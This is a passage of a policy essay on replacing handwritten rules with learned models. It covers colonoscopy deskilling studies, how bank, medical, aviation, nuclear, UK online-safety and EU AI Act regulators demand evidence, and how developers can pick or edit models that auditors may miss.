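In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI during colonoscopies and then stopped. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* covers 13 doctors and 5,013 examinations, done first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

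| | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they used the software was statistically significant. For experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of roughly 5 points to a rise of about 2 between the first and last periods, so a modest loss of skill remains possible. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, so their results are especially uncertain.

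The two studies also addressed different questions, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. If so, a hospital would be most exposed to that loss in the first days after a breakdown.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, says in Scientific American that there is no established remedy. Regular practice without the software may not be enough, because the Polish doctors were already getting it and their rate fell on those days.

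Neither study involved replacing a written rule. A nurse who had stopped using NEWS could probably relearn the table in an afternoon, but recognising a sick patient at the bedside takes years to learn. Nobody yet knows whether nurses would lose that ability if a learned model were used for more of the monitoring.

### What an organisation can keep

Defenders of learned models reply that software can be easier to oversee than the people and paperwork it replaces. A lender can log every input, output and model version, and rerun any decision years later. It can also alter one detail in a million applications and count how many decisions change, which no one could do with loan officers. This argument is strong when the alternative is unaided human judgement, but weaker when it is a scorecard, because a lender can log and test a scorecard in the same way and can also read it.

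They also point out that people overlook faults in readable rules, and both the apartment experiments and the history of the liver score support this. An organisation that never reviews its rule book loses little actual oversight by switching to a learned model, although it does lose the option to start reviewing its rules.

Strandburg proposes a middle course between banning inscrutable models and treating them as technical tools that need no explanation. A public body would publish the outcome its model predicts, its inputs and the instructions for staff, and would keep a record, open to outsiders, of the training data and test results. Trade secrecy would not excuse it from describing these parts of the rule. She also wants smaller agencies and advocacy groups to share data scientists, since test results are of little use to a group with nobody to interpret them.

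Other parts of oversight have to be built in before the switch. A lender can let outside auditors run their own test cases, so that people contesting a decision don't have to rely on the explanation the lender chose. A hospital can keep calculating NEWS in the background and have staff review patients on whom the two systems disagree, which would help staff notice failures and keep the chart ready for use. These measures cost money every year, and a budget based only on the savings from automation will omit them.

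## What regulators ask for before approval

Organisations are more likely to pay for such measures if a regulator requires them. But regulators differ widely in the evidence they ask for before a learned model goes into use, and several ask for little or none for a handwritten rule. The table compares seven sets of requirements.

| Requirements | Who supplies the evidence | Compared with what | When | Does complexity need a reason? |
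|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU banks' capital models | The bank | Simpler approaches | Before use | Yes |
| US banks' models | The bank, under guidance it can ignore | The bank's choice | Usually before use | No, though complexity counts as a risk |
| US medical software | The manufacturer | A device already on the market | Before sale, unless exempt | No, though readable software may be exempt |
| European aviation (proposed) | The applicant | The present level of safety | Before approval | No |
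| US nuclear plants | The operator | The plant's existing safety analysis | Before a significant change | No |
| UK rules on illegal posts | The platform | Nothing fixed | Before and during use | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | The developer | Nothing fixed | Before sale, from December 2027 | No |

### European banks have to justify complexity

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Large European banks can use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, if their supervisor approves the models first. A bank saves money when its model makes loans look safer than they are, so the supervisor has good reason to question its choice of model.

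In its guide to internal models, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) classifies a model as machine learning if it is very complex and hard to explain, for example because it has many parameters. Logistic regression does not count. This exclusion makes sense for an ordinary regression with a dozen inputs, but a regression with many terms for pairs of inputs, like the one Faisal and colleagues built, can be nearly as hard to follow as boosted trees and would escape the extra requirements for machine learning.

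A bank that wants to use machine learning has to do four main things.

1. It weighs the model's complexity against the gain in performance and avoids complexity it doesn't need. It can also count benefits such as more efficient decisions.
2. Its validators, who must be independent of the developers, challenge that judgement. They check whether the results hold up with other methods, other settings and other random starting points, and on data from later periods.
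3. It gives an economic reason for the inputs. EU law requires risk estimates to be "plausible and intuitive", so if the link between inputs and output is unclear, the bank uses post-hoc explanations and documents their weaknesses.
4. It records enough for someone else to rebuild the model, including the random seeds and sometimes the order of the training records.

The ECB's first requirement is close to Lukas's Compression Superiority Test, and neither sets a minimum for the gain. On FICO's data, logistic regression on banded inputs matched boosted trees, so a bank with similar data could hardly justify the trees by their performance. If the trees' AUROC were 0.02 higher, the bank and the ECB could reasonably disagree about whether that was enough.

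The third requirement is weaker than it seems because explanation methods often disagree, so a bank could pick the one that makes its model look intuitive. The ECB expects validators to review the chosen methods at least once a year, but this helps prevent the problem only if they also try other methods.

The ECB generally treats a bank's switch from a traditional model to machine learning as a material change, which requires the ECB's permission. If the bank's evidence is poor, it must keep the old model. Banks can't avoid needing permission by splitting a large change into several small ones. If a model updates itself, the bank must prevent it from making material changes automatically and watch for small updates that together amount to a material change.

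After approval, the ECB also treats frequent staff overrides of a model's output as a strong reason to question the model's design, particularly its complexity. Overrides are therefore a useful measure of oversight, although a low number could mean either that the model is good or that staff no longer feel able to disagree with it.

### US guidance leaves out the simplest and newest systems

In April 2026 three US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It applies to a bank's models generally, whereas the ECB's guide covers only those that determine capital.

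SR 26-2 describes what evidence a bank should have for a model, but it is not enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for ignoring it, though they can act if poor control of a model leads the bank to break the law or take unsafe risks. A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If the business need is urgent, it can start earlier, but should then consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

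The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no basis in statistical, economic or financial theory. A point table that a bank fitted to repayment records is still a model, but one that a committee made up may not be. A rule with less evidence behind it can therefore face fewer checks. When the bank considers replacing that rule, it validates the new model, but the guidance includes no instruction to check how well the old rule worked. This makes the old rule easy to keep and leaves the bank without a tested baseline. Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic, and a similar rule at a US bank would probably fall outside the guidance.

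The guidance also excludes generative AI, such as language models that write text, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own. The regulators excluded both because they are new and changing quickly, and they tell banks to decide on suitable controls themselves. If a bank replaced the boosted trees it used to assess loan applications with a language model that reads each applicant's file, the guidance would no longer apply, even though the language model would be harder to check. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the OCC, which supervises national banks, the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including these two kinds. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

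For the models it covers, SR 26-2 accepts several ways to show that a design is sound. An older financial model may rest on a theory that a validator can examine. Where that is impractical, as it probably is for a neural network, the bank can measure how interpretable the model is or benchmark it against other models. Under the ECB's approach, a comparison has to show that the model's complexity was worthwhile, while in the US it can replace a theoretical argument. The US bank also chooses the other models, and the research comparisons showed that a poorly tuned model is easy to beat.

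### Medical software and the device already on the market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most moderate-risk medical devices, including software, by comparing them with a device already legally on the market. The manufacturer must show that its product has the same intended use as the earlier one. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the difference raises no new kinds of safety question and that the product is as safe and effective as the earlier one. A device with no suitable predecessor needs a different and usually more demanding review.

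Regulators therefore compare a new deterioration score with another product, not with the chart on the ward. A company can obtain clearance without showing that its score beats NEWS, and can often rely on past records instead of a trial that measures mortality. Performance can also drift over a series of clearances, because each product has to match only its predecessor. A hospital that wants to know whether a cleared score is better than its chart still has to look for a study like the one at Yale.

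#### Approving changes in advance

A company that retrains a cleared model may need a new clearance, which discourages it from correcting faults. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes, how the company will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks.

Suppose a company wants to refit its deterioration model every year. It might plan to test each new version at three hospitals whose records it did not use for fitting, and to release it only if its AUROC is at least 0.80 and its share of correct alarms has fallen by no more than 1 percentage point. A version that passes can go straight into use. If the company wants to add nurses' written notes as an input, which the plan doesn't cover, it has to go back to the FDA.

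This has an advantage over letting the company choose how to test each version, because the company commits to a pass mark before it sees the result. It is harder to apply to a product like Epic's second sepsis model, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. The right alarm threshold for that model varied widely between sites, so a company's plan would have to cover testing at every hospital.

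#### Software that needs no clearance

Some software avoids this process entirely. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
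3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not direct it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its advice independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

The fourth condition favors software whose reasoning a clinician can evaluate. According to an article in the National Law Review, such software is probably outside the device rules if it also meets the other conditions, but companies should expect oversight if the logic is obscure. A clear rule can still be wrong, as the oxygen points in the original NEWS were for some patients.

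The FDA revised its interpretation on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The new version is more lenient toward software that gives one recommendation instead of a list of options, if only one option is clinically appropriate. The National Law Review points out that it doesn't explain how the FDA will decide when only one option is appropriate.

The FDA also removed most of its earlier language about decisions that staff must make quickly. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argues that urgent alarms still need clearance, contrary to what some readers concluded, because the guidance still lists software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours as a device. By the same reasoning, eCARTv5, which predicts death or a move to intensive care, would still be a device.

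#### Why only some hospital scores were cleared

The FDA cleared eCARTv5 in 2024, while hundreds of hospitals had installed Epic's first sepsis model without clearance. Timing and the companies' choices probably explain the difference. Accuracy doesn't, because the FDA never compared the two models. When Epic released its model in 2018, the exemption from device regulation for some clinical software was two years old, and the FDA had published only draft guidance on how it would interpret the exemption. The final guidance, published in 2022, made clear that software giving urgent warnings of conditions such as sepsis was a device. By then many hospitals already had the model in their records software, and it stayed in use.

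A score without FDA clearance has often never been submitted, so the absence of clearance doesn't show that the FDA examined the score and found it inadequate. A cleared score comes with some evidence reviewed by an outside body, whereas a hospital has to check an uncleared one itself. Researchers did not publish their large test of the first version of Epic's score until 2021.

### Aircraft and nuclear plants

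Aviation authorities have long approved ordinary software by requiring the developer to trace each safety requirement to the code that carries it out and then test that code. Nobody can do this with a neural network, because no single weight carries out a requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence about how developers build and test a model. Its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. A developer first defines the operating conditions, then shows that the training and test data cover them. The developer tests the model on data not used for training and checks that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the trained one.

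If a camera system helps pilots line up with a runway but the developer trained it only in daylight, its defined operating conditions exclude night landings, and the aircraft needs a way to detect when the system is outside those conditions. These requirements directly address distribution shift, but they work less well for conditions that nobody thought to list.

In 2025 EASA proposed turning this approach into detailed specifications, partly to meet the EU's AI Act. It expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover models trained on data with or without labels. Generative AI and reinforcement learning, the method used to train the cooling-plant controller, would come later. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general specifications to particular parts of aviation,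 and Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows this phase running until 2027. Until then, developers have guidance but no settled rules. ACAS Xa did not need such rules because it is not a learned model.

Even complete specifications can't remove the limit Butler and Finelli found on testing for extremely rare failures. If a failure would be catastrophic, the developer would have to restrict what the learned component can do or add a simpler system that can take over.

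US nuclear regulation favors the existing plant more strongly. An operator can make some changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but it needs approval first if a change would more than minimally increase the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions, or if it could cause a type of accident that the plant's safety analysis does not cover. The operator must determine whether a change needs approval and record its reasoning.

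Some uses of learned models pass this test much more easily than others. A model that predicts when a pump outside the safety systems will need maintenance can be wrong without affecting the reactor's protection. An operator that wanted a neural network to decide when to shut the reactor down would have to show that the network could not fail in any new way. That would be very difficult, and the written shutdown limits would stay in place while the operator tried.

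In September 2024 the US, Canadian and British nuclear regulators published shared principles for AI. The regulators advise operators to consider how much the system does without a person and how serious a failure would be. The principles help operators judge how much evidence they might need, but don't set a threshold that a learned component must meet.

### Detecting illegal posts in the UK

British regulation of online platforms, by contrast, encourages platforms to adopt learned models. Under the Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom publishes codes of practice that list measures platforms can take to meet their legal duties. The first code on illegal content, from December 2024, recommended matching uploads against known images of child sexual abuse and known web addresses. Ofcom also considered a keyword method for detecting fraud but left it out.

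*Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), announced on 16 November, includes a new code recommending that certain platforms use technology to find abuse images that nobody has identified before. Hash matching can't do this, so in practice platforms will need classifiers. Classifiers would supplement hash matching, which the codes also recommend. If Parliament doesn't object within 40 days, Ofcom can issue the code, which would take effect 21 days later, in 2027 at the earliest. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on extending the approach to other harms.

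Two figures describe such a classifier's accuracy. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of illegal images it catches, and precision is the share of flagged images that are illegal. The table shows two invented settings for a platform that receives 10 million images a day, of which 1,000 are illegal.

| | Cautious setting | Aggressive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal images caught | 700 | 950 |
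| Legal images flagged by mistake | 10 | 1,000 |
| Recall | 70% | 95% |
| Precision | 99% | 49% |

The aggressive setting finds 250 more illegal images a day and wrongly flags 990 more legal ones. Any of those wrong flags could lead a platform to suspect an innocent person of a serious crime. A regulator could set a minimum standard for both figures or leave the balance to the platform.

Smith (2025) notes in *Ofcom’s proactive technology measures* that Ofcom's 2025 proposal described how platforms should assess and configure their technology but set no concrete parameters for how it should perform. Smith, a lawyer, points out that an obligation to detect and remove posts affects freedom of expression, and that human rights law requires such obligations to be clear and certain. With a qualitative standard, two platforms could choose the two settings in the table and both reasonably believe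 they had complied. In Ofcom's defence, a single numerical standard might suit one platform and be harmful on another, because precision depends heavily on how common illegal images are.

Ofcom has a separate power to order a platform to use accredited technology against terrorism or child sexual abuse. To be accredited, a technology will have to meet minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom gave its advice on the standards in May 2026, and a minister must now approve and publish them. Ofcom or another body must then accredit technologies before Ofcom can issue an order (Ofcom, 2023, plan last updated July 2026).

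Ofcom favoured accreditation by audit and rejected compulsory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). An auditor can check whether a developer tested its product carefully. But if the developer chose the test images, the auditor may learn little about how the product performs on other kinds of images. Independent testers could use images the developer had never seen, although few organisations can lawfully hold such material.

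### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act classes certain uses in many fields as high-risk, including deciding who can get credit or public benefits, screening job applicants, and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Developers of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works, and state how accurate it is. They must also design it to keep logs and to allow human oversight.

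None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply to stand-alone systems, including those for credit and employment, from 2 December 2027, and to AI that forms part of a product already under EU safety law from 2 August 2028.

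Systems on the market before those dates get a grace period, which for most private developers lasts until they significantly change the system's design. A company that starts selling a credit model in November 2027 may therefore face fewer requirements than one that waits until January 2028 to test its model for longer. The first company also has a reason not to redesign its model, even if applicants change and the model becomes less accurate.

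When the duties apply, a developer will have to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it won't have to show that its system is better than the one it replaces or that a simpler model would be inadequate. In most of the stand-alone fields, developers will assess their own compliance. The Act also doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people. If a benefits agency bought a learned model to estimate overpayments, it would have to document the model and provide for human oversight, but it would have no duties under the Act if it wrote a rule-based system like Robodebt.

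### Choosing a favourable model

Most of these regulators examine the model that a developer submits, not the ones it tried and discarded. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) shows that this leaves the developer free to choose the model whose decisions it prefers. As the Rashomon effect implies, a developer can usually build many models that are about equally accurate but disagree about particular people.

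The researchers trained between 2,398 and 2,782 models on each of four public data sets and kept those whose error was no more than 1% above that of a carefully chosen reference model. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). They then counted the people for whom at least one of the remaining models reversed the reference model's decision.

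| Data | People tested | Decision reversible | After further checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO loan applicants | 1,899 | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| US defendants (COMPAS) | 563 | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| German loan applicants | 200 | 48.5% | 35.0% |
| US incomes | 9,761 | 4.6% | 3.4% |

The further checks required the models to rank people well, give realistic probabilities and, where the data allowed, treat groups at least as equally as the reference model did. These checks reduced the problem but left most of it. Reversing different people's decisions may take different models, so the percentages do not show how many decisions any one model would reverse. The experiment is therefore most relevant to a dispute about one person, in which a lender could look for an accurate model that supports its original refusal.

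Totals can also differ between models with nearly equal error. Chou and colleagues estimated how much of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California was due to climate change. The reference model put it at 32%. Other models within 1% of its error gave estimates from −11% to 48%, where a negative figure would mean that climate change had reduced the risk. A bank's capital requirement is also a total over many predictions, and the researchers mention that a bank might prefer a model that makes its borrowers look safer.

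#### What an auditor could catch

A developer can also train a model normally and then edit its numbers to change one person's result. Suppose a model scores people by adding the values from two small decision trees. The first tree gives either A or C, and the second gives either B or D. One applicant gets A and B, another gets A and D, and a third gets C and B. If the developer adds 0.5 to A and B and subtracts 0.5 from C and D, the first applicant's score rises by 1 and the other two scores stay the same.

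This works for almost anyone if the model has enough numbers to edit. The boosted trees for the FICO data had 12,748 endings for 7,545 distinguishable groups of applicants, and the researchers could reverse the decision for every applicant in the records they used to score the model. With a scorecard of only 60 numbers, a developer could isolate at most 60 kinds of applicant this way, and anyone who read the table might notice the odd values. This benefit of a small model doesn't depend on how well people use explanations.

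The next table shows which kinds of interference an auditor could detect, according to Chou and colleagues.

| What the auditor has | Edited model | Model picked from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Missed | Missed |
| The above, and the chance to run test cases | Missed | Missed |
| The above, and the training data and code | Caught | Missed |
| The above, and a plan registered before training | Caught | Caught |

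An auditor with the data and code can detect an edited model by retraining it and getting different numbers. Retraining won't reveal that the developer picked the model from many, because the chosen model did come from that code and data. The auditor also needs to know how the developer had planned to choose, and pre-registration means recording that plan before the work begins.

A review covered 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in ten settings, including credit scoring, bank models, hiring and criminal justice. The reviewers used a language model to search for the documents and then read them closely. They found no setting that requires pre-registration, although some scientists register their analyses voluntarily. SR 26-2 doesn't guarantee anyone outside the bank any information about the model. EU bank supervisors can in some cases obtain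 the code and data, which lets them detect that a bank edited a model but not that it picked the model from many.

The ECB expects validators to check how much a model's results depend on the method, the settings and the random starting point, so they might notice if the bank has chosen a model that gives unusually low risk estimates. This is only a partial safeguard, because the validators work for the bank and examine the model after the developers have chosen it.

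The survey did not cover medicine, aviation, nuclear power or content moderation. Medicine has come closest to closing the gap. Chou and colleagues cite the FDA's requirement that companies specify their statistical analyses before a drug trial. The FDA's advance plans for software changes apply the same idea to later versions of a model. Neither requires a company to disclose how many models it tried before first applying for clearance.

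A bank could register a short plan that lists the methods it will try and the number of settings for each, names the records it will keep for the final test, and states that it will submit the model with the lowest error on separate validation records unless a readable model's error is within a set margin of the lowest. Chou and colleagues think registration suits a single analysis, such as expert evidence in court, better than a model that a company continually updates, because even the outcome such a model predicts may change. For those models, they recommend keeping dated versions. A lender could then settle a complaint using the version that made the decision, and could not rerun the application through newer versions until one produced another refusal.
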